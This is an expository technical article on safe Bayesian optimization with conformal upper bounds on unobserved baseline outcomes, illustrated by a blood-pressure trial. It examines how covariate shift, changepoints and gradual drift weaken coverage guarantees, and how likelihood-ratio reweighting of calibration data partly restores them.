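# Changepoints and gradual drift in the inputs of safe online learning: pausing, recalibrating and time-decaying weights

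## How a safe learner uses past cases to judge new actions

A safe online learning system learns by acting, one step at a time, and must keep the harm it does while learning within some limit. Sometimes the limit is absolute, such as a ceiling on a patient's blood pressure. Often it is relative, and a new action is acceptable if it turns out about as well as the baseline policy would have in the same case. The baseline policy is an established way of acting, and the usual example is a hospital's standard of care.

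A relative limit is hard to check because once a learner has tried something new, nobody can observe what the baseline policy would have achieved instead. That outcome has to be estimated from past cases, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that those cases resemble present ones. Over a long run, the resemblance can disappear suddenly (a changepoint) or little by little (gradual drift). For this setting, *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) combines two existing tools: a search procedure that avoids actions it predicts to be unsafe, and a way of putting an upper bound on the unobserved baseline outcome.

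### A trial with a moving comparison

Their motivating example is a clinical trial of a new drug for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. Patients arrive one after another, T of them in all. For each patient the learner picks a treatment, and the doctors measure how far the pressure fell, Y(new). Standard care would have produced some fall of its own, Y(base). The treatment counts as safe if

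Y(new) ≥ Y(base) − ω

where ω is a tolerance that the designers of the trial choose. With a tolerance of 5 mmHg, and a patient whose pressure would have fallen by 15 under standard care, a fall of 11 is acceptable and a fall of 9 is not. No learner can try new things and promise never to break such a rule, so the designers also choose a violation rate α, the share of steps on which they will put up with a breach.

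Before the trial starts, the hospital gathers records of patients under standard care: their covariates (features such as age, which doctors know before the outcome), treatment and result. It uses some of these records to train a prediction model and holds back the rest as a calibration set. In the simplest version, the records and the trial both belong to Hospital A. Avery and colleagues also consider trials that run at Hospital B, which serves older people, that move there halfway through, or that draw a growing share of their later recruits from there.

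### Searching inside a safe set

The search procedure is safe Bayesian optimization, which works with two unknown functions of the action x. The objective f(x) is the quantity the trial is meant to maximize, for instance information about the drug. The constraint q(x) is zero or above when the action is safe, so in the trial q is Y(new) − Y(base) + ω. In the standard setting, the learner observes the values of f and q only at the actions it has tried and has to estimate them for other actions.

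*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) models each function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution and similar actions tend to have similar values. Given the results so far, the model provides a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ for every untried action. The standard deviation is generally small near actions the learner has tried and large far from them. The ends of the interval μ ± βσ are the optimistic and pessimistic estimates, and a larger β widens the interval.

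The safe set includes every action whose pessimistic constraint value, μ − βσ, is at least zero, so raising β shrinks the set. It also includes a few actions known to be safe from the start, which in the trial would include standard care.

Within the safe set, the learner considers only actions that could be the best or could expand the set. An action could be the best if its optimistic objective value is at least as high as the best pessimistic value among the safe actions. It could expand the set if a good result there would admit new actions. The learner tries the candidate with the largest uncertainty about either f or q, observes the result, updates both models and repeats. After the last step, it recommends the safe action with the highest pessimistic objective value.

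In the original method, SafeOpt, β follows from an assumption about how irregular the constraint function can be. The learner is guaranteed to avoid all unsafe actions with high probability, but only if this assumption is right, and in practice people rarely know whether it is. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated searches of 50 steps each, using a Gaussian process whose smoothness setting did not match the true function. SafeOpt is designed to avoid all violations, but its violation rate was above 30% for a considerable part of the run.

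### Making each violation count

Their own version drops the assumption about the constraint and, in exchange, gives up on zero violations. It keeps a running tally, which they call the excess violation rate and which appears here as Δ. After each step the tally changes by the rule

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η (errₜ − a)

Here errₜ is 1 if step t broke the constraint and 0 if it did not, η is an update rate, and a is a per-step target. The tally jumps after a violation and slides down a little after a clean step. It then sets the caution factor:

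βₜ₊₁ = F⁻¹( (clip(Δₜ₊₁) + 1) / 2 )

F⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and clip limits its input to the range from 0 to 1. When the tally is zero, β is zero and the learner uses the predicted constraint values without adjustment. As the tally nears 1, β grows without limit. When the tally is 1 or more, β is infinite and the learner can choose only the actions known to be safe from the start.

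The proof of safety depends on this last feature. A tally of 1 or more rules out a violation on the next step, so the tally can never climb past 1 + η(1 − a). But the tally is simply η times the number of violations in excess of a per step, added to its starting value Δ₁. A ceiling on the tally is therefore a ceiling on the number of violations. If the designers set

a = (Tα − 1 − 1/η + Δ₁/η) / (T − 1)

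the ceiling comes out at αT violations in T steps, whatever the constraint function looks like. In a test on film recommendations, where a rating below four stars counted as unsafe, the method kept the share of unsafe recommendations under control at each of the targets that Zhang and colleagues tried. SafeOpt missed its target of zero.

The idea of adjusting to one's own errors comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They widened a prediction interval after each miss and narrowed it after each hit, and proved that the long-run miss frequency approaches its target for any sequence of data. Their rule needs the true outcome after every step. The rule of Zhang and colleagues likewise needs a measurement of the constraint, though in one variant the measurement can be noisy.

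### The outcome nobody sees

The blood-pressure trial has no such reading. A patient who gets the new drug does not also get standard care, so half of the constraint is a measurement and the other half is missing. Avery and colleagues fill the gap with an upper bound U on the missing outcome, the baseline bound, and let the learner work with

q(x) = Y(new) − U + ω

They use an upper bound because the danger is that standard care would have done very well. On steps where the learner gives standard care, there is nothing to compare, so they set q equal to ω.

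The learner cannot also calibrate the bound with feedback from new treatments. The rule of Gibbs and Candès requires knowing whether the true baseline outcome lay above U, and nobody observes that outcome after a new treatment. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, studied forecasts whose true outcomes arrive only some of the time. They proved that the observed data alone cannot determine how often the forecasts miss when the outcome stays hidden. The trial does reveal the baseline outcome whenever the learner falls back on standard care, but calibrating on those steps would not secure Tu and Giesecke's long-run guarantee, which requires outcomes to go missing completely at random. The learner returns to standard care when the alternatives look risky, so whether the baseline outcome is missing depends on the perceived risk.

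The bound therefore has to come from past cases. Because the algorithm of Avery and colleagues computes errₜ from U, it counts breaches of the estimated constraint rather than the true one. If U is too low, real harm goes uncounted and β does not rise. The feedback that makes the method of Zhang and colleagues so robust does not protect against a bad baseline bound.

### Building the bound

The safe learner uses split conformal prediction to judge new actions from past cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) give a short recipe for this method in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. In the trial, it works as follows.

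The learner fits any prediction model to the training records to predict a patient's outcome under standard care. It then computes a score, S = actual outcome − predicted outcome, for each of the n patients in the calibration set. Avery and colleagues keep the sign because only outcomes better than predicted can exceed an upper bound. The learner uses a chosen miss rate ε, the allowed probability that the true baseline outcome lies above the upper bound U, and finds the value that a share 1 − ε of the scores do not exceed. For the present patient, U is the model's prediction plus that value.

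One correction remains. The present patient's score belongs in the list with the others, but it is unknown, so the method enters it at the worst possible value, plus infinity:

U = prediction + the (1 − ε) quantile of {S₁, …, Sₙ, +∞}

With 500 calibration patients and ε = 0.01, the quantile is the 496th smallest score. With fewer than 99 patients it is infinite, and no new treatment can pass. Tu and Giesecke have the same problem in their forecasts and substitute the largest score in the list. The resulting bound is finite but can miss the true value, and they need an extra assumption to recover their long-run guarantee.

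The guarantee behind the recipe depends on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence as exchangeable when it is "equally likely to appear in any order". Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. If the records of the 500 past patients and the present one, including their outcomes under standard care, are exchangeable, then nothing in the shuffled records shows which patient is the present one. Her score is therefore equally likely to hold any of the 501 ranks, and the chance that it is among the top five is just under 1%, ties aside. The true baseline outcome exceeds U only if her score is among those five.

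This argument holds even if the prediction model is poor. A poor model produces large scores and hence a high bound, which makes the learner safe but overly cautious. Suppose the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg under standard care and the quantile is 9. Then the bound U is 21, and with a tolerance of 5 the new treatment must achieve a fall of at least 16 to count as safe, which is 4 more than the model predicts for standard care. A drug exactly as good as the old one would mostly fail this test, and the learner would keep returning to standard care.

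The argument does require that past and present patients be interchangeable. Hospital B's older population breaks that condition. Avery and colleagues therefore give more weight to the calibration patients who resemble the new ones, assuming that correct weights make the cases interchangeable again (weighted exchangeability).

### Two error rates in one budget

The true constraint can fail on a step that the learner has already counted as a violation. It can also fail unnoticed, because the baseline outcome lay above U. Avery and colleagues make room for the unnoticed failures by lowering the target for the counted ones from α to α′:

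α′ + ε(1 − α′) ≤ α, which gives α′ ≤ (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

In the experiments, α is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, so α′ is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091. α′ replaces α in the formula for the per-step target. With T = 100, η = 0.2 and a starting tally of zero, the target is (9.09 − 1 − 5)/99, or about 0.031, which is a failure rate of about 3% compared with the 10% allowed.

Most of that reduction comes from the terms 1 + 1/η, not from the unseen baseline. These terms set aside six violations for the time the tally needs to reach its ceiling. At these settings, a counted violation raises the tally by 0.194 and a clean step lowers it by 0.006, so the learner needs about 31 clean steps to offset one violation. Six violations in a row at the start would restrict it to its initial safe actions for the next 27 steps. It can count at most nine violations over the whole run.

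The same arithmetic limits how short or strict a trial can be. At these settings the per-step target falls to zero when T is 66, and the proof requires a positive target. The blood-pressure example allows a violation rate of only 1%, so ε must be below 0.01. With ε at 0.005 and η still at 0.2, the target is positive only if the trial has more than about 1,200 patients. Raising the update rate η to 10, the value Zhang and colleagues used for their film recommendations, reduces this to about 220 patients, but a single violation then sends the learner straight back to its initial safe set.

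Comparing a new treatment with several baselines uses up the budget faster because the miss rates add up. In an example from Avery and colleagues, four estimated quantities, each with ε = 0.01, reduce an overall α of 0.05 to an α′ of about 0.01.

### A probability at each step, or an average over the run

The safety theorem of Avery and colleagues states that, under weighted exchangeability, the constraint holds at each step t with probability at least 1 − α. Their proof does not establish this. It relies on the miss rate ε, which is a probability for each case, and on α′, which comes from a theorem of Zhang and colleagues that limits the share of violations over a whole run. Avery and colleagues treat this share as the probability of a violation at step t without explaining why.

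The run-average guarantee allows six unsafe treatments in a row at the start of a 100-patient trial, even though a violation may have been almost certain for each of those six patients. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) gives the extreme example of a deliberately worthless predictor that issues infinite and empty intervals on a fixed schedule. This predictor doesn't use the data, yet its average coverage returns exactly to the target at the end of each cycle.

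*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that a strict guarantee on average coverage can make coverage at each step less accurate. Guaranteeing coverage at each step requires assumptions about the data, while guaranteeing average coverage does not. The paper considers algorithms whose average coverage over T steps must stay within order T^(−b) of the target on every possible data sequence. It proves that such an algorithm can still match the per-step accuracy of split conformal prediction on well-behaved data, up to a constant factor, when b is at most 1/2, but not when b is larger. The Gibbs and Candès rule with a constant step size meets the stricter guarantee of b = 1, and its per-step coverage keeps fluctuating even when the data never change.

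A weaker claim than the theorem still holds, and it is enough for many purposes. When the per-step target is positive, counted violations never exceed α′T. With exchangeable cases, the expected number of unnoticed misses is at most εT. The expected share of true violations is therefore at most α′ + ε, which is 0.101 at the paper's settings. Lowering this limit to 0.1 without changing α′ would require showing that misses are no more common on steps that look safe than on the others, which is doubtful because a step passes more easily when the bound happens to be low. Setting α′ to α − ε avoids this problem and makes the target only slightly stricter, at 0.090 instead of 0.091.

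The conformal guarantee holds only on average, over draws of the calibration set as well as over present cases, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain. A trial draws its calibration set once and uses it for every patient, so an unlucky draw makes the bound too low for many of them. Gui and colleagues cite a limit on the typical size of this error for cases drawn independently from one population. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of past cases.

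### Tests with inputs that do not change over time

Avery and colleagues tried the method on a chemical reaction simulator and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. In the simulator, the learner chose a temperature and an acidity to maximise the yield of a reaction. The outcome to protect was selectivity minus yield, and the baseline policy picked settings at random from a narrow range. The simulator could replay each step under the baseline policy, so the true baseline outcomes were available for checking.

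In the MovieLens test, the learner had to recommend less popular films while keeping ratings from falling too far below those for a baseline that picked at random from the five most popular films. Every test user had rated those five films, and these ratings served as the missing outcomes. The calibration users were different people from the test users, so this test also relied on weights.

On both problems, the violations the learner counted stayed below α, and few of them were violations of the true constraint. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer with no constraint went far over the limit. An idealised learner that knew the true baseline outcomes came closer to α without exceeding it, and the gap between the two learners shows how much of the allowance the upper bound leaves unused. With a higher tolerance ω, the learner retreated to the baseline less often and reached better objective values.

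These results come from ten random seeds per setting and two fairly easy problems. They support the average guarantee but cannot test the per-step one. In further runs on synthetic functions, Avery and colleagues added noise to the data and made the prediction model worse. The violation rate stayed below α, and the learner used the baseline more often. Avery and colleagues also warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough by itself for most high-risk uses, including medicine. The rate counts a slight shortfall and a disastrous one equally.

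## How a change in the inputs breaks the bound

The mix of patients usually changes during a trial that runs for months. Whether the new mix breaks the baseline bound depends on what has changed and on how well the prediction model works for the patients who have become more common. The speed of the change determines when the bound breaks.

### What changes and how fast

Let X be a patient's covariates and Y the outcome under standard care. Their joint distribution is the product of P(X), which describes how often each kind of patient turns up, and P(Y | X), which describes the outcomes among patients of one kind. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone, while concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), with or without a change in P(X).

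Changes in the inputs also differ in timing. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) locates a change by the steps at which it begins and is complete. If these are the same step, the change is a changepoint, a jump from one fixed distribution to another; otherwise it is gradual drift. During gradual drift, two populations may coexist for a while, with more and more cases coming from the new one, or a single population may change little by little. Many researchers call only the first of these "gradual", but in both the distribution of the next case moves slightly at each step, which is what matters for the bound. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines gradual change by a maximum amount of movement within a chosen period, so the label depends on the period. For example, a hospital move that takes two weeks is a jump for a trial that enrols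 one patient a week but gradual drift for one that enrols fifty a day.

Real changes do not always fit one category, and the category can depend on which covariates are recorded. When the blood-pressure trial moves from Hospital A to Hospital B halfway through, the age mix changes abruptly. This is covariate shift if a 70-year-old at B responds to standard care as a 70-year-old at A does. But if B's 70-year-olds more often have kidney disease, which the trial does not record, outcomes at a given age change too, and the move is a concept shift.

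Drift can also be gradual, as when recruitment shifts slowly from hospital A to hospital B. Each patient still comes from one hospital or the other, and only the probability of each changes over time.

A new disease strain is harder to classify as concept shift or covariate shift. If doctors cannot tell the strains apart, patients with identical records start to have different outcomes, which is concept shift. If a laboratory test identifies the strain, the strain is a covariate and its arrival is formally a covariate shift. But the calibration set has no patients with the new strain, so the likelihood ratio weight, which measures how much more common an input is now than when the calibration data were collected, would be infinite. The coverage guarantee that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for covariate shift requires a finite weight, so it would not apply.

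*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the change of seasons as an example of recurring drift. A calibration set gathered over a full year matches the year's overall mix of inputs but not the mix in most weeks. The bound could miss too often every winter and too rarely every summer, even if its average miss rate over the year is on target.

Some changes affect inputs and outcomes together. Suppose a disease spreads from 10% to 20% of patients, while the share with a cough stays at 80% among the sick and 20% among the healthy. The share of all patients with a cough rises from 26% to 32%, so P(X) has changed. The chance that a coughing patient has the disease rises from 31% to 50%, so P(Y | X) has changed as well. Statisticians call this label shift, and weights based on the inputs alone do not correct it.

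Avery and colleagues limit their remedies to covariate shift, on the grounds that a change in the covariates is often detectable. A pure concept shift leaves the covariates unchanged and shows only in the baseline outcomes, most of which are never observed in the trial.

### Two age groups

Take a bound with a promised miss rate of 10%. It misses for 5% of young patients and for 30% of old ones, whose outcomes are harder to predict. At Hospital A, 80% of the patients are young, so the overall miss rate is

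0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

which is what the designers asked for. At Hospital B, only 30% are young:

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%

Neither group has changed, and the bound still misses for 5% of the young and 30% of the old, but the old are now the majority. The bound's actual success rate is 12.5 percentage points below the promised rate, a shortfall called the coverage gap. The learner does not detect this gap because it counts its violations with the same faulty bound.

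Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the cause with a similar two-group example. Most of the calibration scores came from the group with small errors, so the margin that the bound adds to each prediction is too small for a population made up mostly of the other group. Giving the old patients' scores more weight would raise the margin.

If the trial had moved to a clinic where 95% of the patients are young, the miss rate would have fallen to 6.25%. This change in the inputs would have made the patients safer, but the trial would have been more cautious than necessary.

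A change of a given size can therefore raise or lower the miss rate. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of outcomes whose variability changes over time. A prediction interval misses more often if the outcomes become more variable and less often if they become less variable. For a one-sided bound, the sign of the errors also matters, and a change that makes standard care less effective lowers the miss rate.

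*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) calls a shift benign if the model's performance does not get substantially worse, and argues that an alarm should ignore such shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) measures harm by how much the average loss rises above its level under the original distribution.

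Benign shifts are easy to find in real data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, looked closely at four datasets, including one on the readmission of diabetes patients and one on credit defaults. Five standard detectors all distinguished the old inputs from the new ones, scoring at least 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the loss of accuracy stayed below about 4.8 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm. That threshold would be far too high for a baseline bound with a promised miss rate of 1%, because a rise of 4 percentage points would mean five times as many misses.

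### A limit on the damage

How much harm a change can do depends on how different the old and new distributions are. Total variation distance measures this as the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same value. The distance between the two hospitals' age mixes is 0.5, because the probability of a young patient falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

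*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) uses the more general property that when one distribution replaces another, the average of any bounded quantity changes by at most its range times the total variation distance between the two. In the example, the chance of a miss ranges from 5% to 30%, a range of 25 points. The total variation distance is one half, so the average can change by at most 12.5 points, which is exactly the coverage gap.

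This calculation needs the miss rate in each group, which a trial usually does not know. The theorem of Barber and colleagues does without it. Give each calibration case a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and give the present case a weight of 1. Divide every weight by the total, so that they add up to 1, and call the results w̃ᵢ. The margin is now the weighted quantile of the scores. Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores with the present one in last place, and let Sⁱ be the same list after score i and the present score have traded places. Then

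P(Y(base) ≤ U) ≥ 1 − ε − Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(S, Sⁱ)

where the sum runs over the calibration cases and TV is the total variation distance. The sum is an upper limit on the coverage gap. It holds for any joint distribution, even if the cases depend on one another.

TV(S, Sⁱ) measures how well an observer who knew both distributions could tell whether the swap had happened. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap is undetectable, so all the distances are zero and the full guarantee holds. Using fixed weights therefore does not reduce coverage when nothing has changed.

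The proof extends the ranking argument for the unweighted bound. A case counts as strange if its score lies above the weighted (1 − ε) quantile of the whole list. By the definition of a quantile, the strange cases hold at most a share ε of the total weight.

We now pick one of the n + 1 positions at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and swap the case there with the present one. (If the pick is the present case itself, nothing moves.) If the bound missed, the present score was above the threshold, which was computed with plus infinity in place of that score. In the swapped list, real scores replace the infinity, and no calibration case weighs more than the present one, so the threshold can only stay the same or fall. The present score is therefore still above the threshold, and the randomly chosen position now holds a strange case.

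So the miss rate is at most the probability that the chosen position is strange after the swap. If swaps did not change the list's distribution, this probability would equal the probability that a randomly chosen position is strange in the original list, which is at most ε. In general, swapping case i changes the probability of any event by at most TV(S, Sⁱ). Position i is chosen with probability w̃ᵢ, so it adds at most w̃ᵢ · TV(S, Sⁱ) to the miss rate.

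The theorem's bound depends only on the effect of single swaps, so it can be small even when the sequence as a whole is far from exchangeable. Barber and colleagues describe a series of yes-or-no outcomes whose probability alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. In a long series, a statistician could easily tell the real order from a random shuffle but could hardly detect a swap of two outcomes. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the coverage gap is at most 0.04.

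The limit is loose for large changes. If the cases are independent and d is the distance between the distributions of case i and the present case, the distance after a swap is at most 2d − d². The ages in the example give d = 0.5 and a limit of 0.75, so this calculation allows a miss rate of up to 85%, although the actual rate is 22.5%.

Barber and colleagues also prove a multiplicative limit for independent cases, which is tighter here. If a share 1 − c of the calibration distribution is a copy of the present distribution, and the rest is arbitrary, the miss rate is at most ε / (1 − c). Hospital A's mix consists of two parts Hospital B's mix and five parts extra young patients, so the share is 2/7 and the miss rate is at most 35%. If the promised miss rate ε were 1%, the additive limit would be about 76% and the multiplicative one 3.5%. Avery and colleagues cite only the additive limit,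 although their ε is 0.01.

### Why scores matter more than inputs

The distances in the theorem compare lists of scores, because the bound depends on the calibration outcomes only through their scores. A score is a function of a patient's record, and applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them. So the distance between scores is at most the distance between records, and it can be much smaller.

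In the age example, the distance between the two hospitals' scores is 0.5 times the distance between the scores of young and old patients. If the model's errors had the same distribution in both groups, the move to Hospital B would do no damage, however much the patients' ages changed. A shift in something unrelated to the errors, such as the patients' postcodes, is harmless for the same reason.

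Barber and colleagues work out a case of this kind for linear regression, where the outcome is a linear function of p covariates plus steady random noise, and the covariates may drift or depend on their own past. Under a condition on how the covariates vary together, the distance between the score lists before and after a swap shrinks at least as fast as p/√n as the number of cases n grows. The distance between the raw records can stay above a fixed level however large n is.

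A better prediction model can therefore protect against covariate shift as well as narrow the margin, provided that it removes the differences in error between groups. It does not protect against concept shift, where the scores can move while the covariates look the same, because the model was fitted to a relation between covariates and outcomes that no longer holds. Someone who monitors only the covariates can raise an alarm over a harmless change in postcodes and miss a dangerous change in how patients respond.

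### A gap that cannot be computed in advance

Fixed weights suit a schedule that the designers choose before the trial. Likelihood ratio weights depend on the patients' covariates, so they are computed from data. For weights of this kind Barber and colleagues replace the distances with conditional ones:

gap ≤ E[ Σ w̃ᵢ · TV(S, Sⁱ | w₁, …, wₙ) ]

The observer who tries to detect a swap may now also look at the weights. The observer can infer a patient's age from a weight, and so more easily notice that a young patient and an old one have been swapped. The limit can therefore be well above zero even where exact likelihood ratio weights would restore full coverage.

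Angelopoulos and colleagues also require the present case to have at least as much weight as any calibration case, which the proof needs when the threshold falls. Likelihood ratio weights can break this condition. At Hospital B, a young patient has a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, while the old patients in the calibration set have a weight of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. Avery and colleagues apply the limit to data-dependent weights without discussing this condition. Weights that only shrink as the calibration data get older satisfy it.

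Even with suitable weights, nobody can calculate the limit before the trial. Avery and colleagues explain that the scores require outcomes, which are observed only after an action, and that the baseline outcome is not observed even then if the patient received the new treatment. They add that the calculation would take a great deal of computation, since it needs a separate distance for each new patient and each calibration case. With 500 calibration cases and 100 patients, that is 50,000 distances, each between distributions that the trial would have to estimate.

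Covariates alone cannot show how patients respond to standard care. Two hospitals could send patients with identical covariates who respond differently, and any calculation from the covariates would give the same answer for both. Avery and colleagues therefore say that an estimate from unlabelled data must assume that P(Y | X) or P(X | Y) has not shifted. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) offers a partial workaround. It uses unlabelled test cases to construct two auxiliary score distributions, from which it derives an upper limit on the coverage gap. This limit must be high enough to hold for both hospitals.

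Avery and colleagues print the gap with the wrong sign in their equation 27, which gives coverage of at least 1 − ε + gap. As printed, a change in the inputs would improve the bound. The gap should be subtracted, because their equation 30 defines a new miss rate ε′ = ε + gap and gives coverage of at least 1 − ε′.

With the correct sign, the error budget leaves little room for a gap. Suppose the designers use ε′ instead of ε to set α′, the target for counted violations. With the experiments' settings, the per-step target then stays positive only if the average gap is below about 0.033. The gap in the age example is nearly four times that limit.

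### A jump and a slide

In the two-group example, suppose the trial has 100 patients and the calibration set stays fixed, with all its cases weighted equally. If the trial moves to Hospital B after patient 50, the miss rate jumps from 10% to 22.5%. If recruitment instead shifts steadily from one mix to the other over the whole trial, the miss rate starts near 10% and rises by 0.125 percentage points with each patient.

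The expected number of misses is about 16 in both cases, compared with 10 if nothing had changed. With the jump, all the extra misses fall in the second half of the trial, at a constant rate. With the slide, about half of the extra misses fall on the last 30 patients, and the risk barely changes from one patient to the next. In simulations by Barber and colleagues, coverage under equal weights likewise drops steeply after each jump and declines slowly under drift.

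Misses add up as a trial continues after a jump. Avery and colleagues ran their method on synthetic data whose covariates lay between 0 and 1 before a changepoint and between 4 and 5 after it. When the learner ignored the change, the bound lost its coverage, and early changepoints gave the worst results. The old and new covariates do not overlap in this test, so the distance between the records is 1, and a limit based on that distance allows any miss rate.

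The two kinds of change differ more sharply if patients on standard care keep joining the calibration set. After a jump, each new case comes from the current distribution and reduces the old cases' share of the weight. The limit on the gap falls in proportion to that share, but slowly. With 500 old cases, the share is still about 83% after 100 new ones.

When the distribution drifts steadily, moving a distance δ at each step, a case that is j steps old is at most δj from the present distribution. Barber and colleagues' limit for m equally weighted cases, one from each of the last m steps, is then about δm. This limit keeps growing if the trial keeps every case, but stays level during the drift if the trial keeps only a fixed number of the newest cases. In the age example δ is 0.005, so the newest 20 cases give a limit of 0.1. A bound with a 1% miss rate needs at least 99 cases to be finite,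 and these give a limit of about 0.5.

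## Reweighting the calibration set to match present inputs

If only the covariates have changed, a trial can reweight the cases already in its calibration set instead of waiting for new cases to outweigh the old ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for the weights, and Avery and colleagues use it for the baseline bound.

### The weighted quantile

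The ordinary bound works because nothing in the shuffled records shows which patient is the present one. After a covariate shift, the records give some evidence of which one it is. Suppose someone shuffles one past record from Hospital A, where 80% of patients are young, with the record of the present patient at Hospital B, where 70% are old. One of the two patients is young and the other is old. The chance of drawing a young patient at A and an old one at B is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. So the old patient is the present one with probability 0.56/0.62, or about 90%.

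At Hospital B, the likelihood ratio weight w(x) is 0.375 for the young and 3.5 for the old, and 3.5/(3.5 + 0.375) is again about 90%. With n calibration cases, and the present patient as number n + 1, the chance that record i belongs to the present patient is

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(Xₙ₊₁))

The present score is therefore a draw from the n + 1 scores with these probabilities, and it lies above their weighted (1 − ε) quantile with probability at most ε. Since the present score is unknown, the method again enters it as plus infinity. This cannot hide a miss, because moving a score that is already above the quantile further up leaves the quantile where it was. The bound is

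U = prediction + the (1 − ε) quantile of {S₁, …, Sₙ, +∞} with weights p₁, …, pₙ₊₁

Only the proportions between the weights matter. Multiplying all of them by the same constant leaves every pᵢ unchanged.

The argument needs a property that Tibshirani and colleagues call weighted exchangeability. Records have it if their joint density can be written as

f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁)

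where g does not depend on the order of the records. If every w equals 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Under covariate shift with independent cases, w is 1 in the n calibration positions and the likelihood ratio in the last position. Putting record i last thus multiplies the density by w(Xᵢ), which is why record i has that weight in the quantile.

The guarantee applies to the new mix of patients as a whole. Correct weighting gives the scores of young patients 30% of the total weight and those of old patients 70%, so the threshold rises until 0.3 times the miss rate of the young plus 0.7 times that of the old is the promised 10%. It might then miss for 1% of the young and about 14% of the old. The old would be much safer than before, but their miss rate would still be above 10%.

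Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five covariates. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and kept the rest for testing. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases with probabilities that depended on two of the covariates. The target coverage was 90%. The ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes on average without the shift, but only 82.2% with it. Using exact weights raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

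### Fewer effective cases, and sometimes no bound at all

In the same experiment, coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights than it had without a shift. Weighted quantiles depend mostly on the few cases with large weights, and the effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

To check this explanation, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the unweighted method on the unshifted data, with the calibration set cut to the effective size. Coverage then varied almost exactly as much as it had with weights.

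Suppose Hospital A has 200 calibration cases, 160 young and 40 old. The weights add up to 160 × 0.375 + 40 × 3.5 = 200, and their squares add up to 512.5. The effective sample size is 200²/512.5, or about 78. The hospital would need about 512 cases to have as much information as 200 equally weighted cases provide.

A less obvious drawback is that the present patient's own weight is placed at plus infinity. For an old patient, this weight is 3.5/203.5 of the total, or about 1.7%. With a target miss rate of 1%, the quantile falls within that 1.7% and the bound is infinite. For a young patient, the share is only 0.375/200.375, or about 0.2%, so the bound is finite. The bound may still depend on a single record, because each old calibration patient has over 1.7% of the weight. If an old patient has the highest score, that score sets the margin for every young patient.

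With equal weights, a finite bound at ε = 0.01 requires 99 calibration cases. For a present patient with weight w, it requires about 99w cases if the calibration weights average 1. A finite bound for an old patient at Hospital B therefore requires about 347 cases, and with that many, the margin is the highest score in the set.

Until the hospital has that many, no new treatment can pass the test for an old patient, and 70% of the patients at Hospital B are old. The hospital knows a patient's age in advance, so it can calculate that the bound will be infinite and give standard care. The algorithm of Avery and colleagues computes the bound only after the treatment. As written, it would count every new treatment of an old patient as a violation, however well the treatment worked, until the number of violations forced the learner back to the baseline policy.

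The largest share also limits how tight the guarantee can be. When there are no ties, the coverage of the unweighted bound exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1). Tibshirani and colleagues could not give a comparable limit for the weighted bound without further conditions on the weights, because a single case can have a large part of the total weight.

### Estimating the ratio without outcomes

A hospital rarely knows the likelihood ratio, but it can estimate it from covariates alone. It pools the calibration records with the records of new patients and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If p(x) is the estimated probability that a patient with covariates x is new, then

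w(x) = (number of calibration records / number of new records) × p(x) / (1 − p(x))

The first factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples. Suppose the first 50 patients at Hospital B are 15 young and 35 old. The odds of being new are 15/160, or about 0.094, among the young and 35/40, or 0.875, among the old. The first factor is 200/50, or 4, and multiplying the odds by it gives 0.375 and 3.5, as before.

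This factor cancels in the exact method, and Tibshirani and colleagues leave it out. It matters when an implementation treats one weight differently from the others. Without the factor, the 200 calibration weights add up to 50. If the present patient then gets a fixed weight of 1 instead of their own weight, plus infinity has 1/51 of the total, which exceeds ε = 0.01, so the bound is infinite for everyone.

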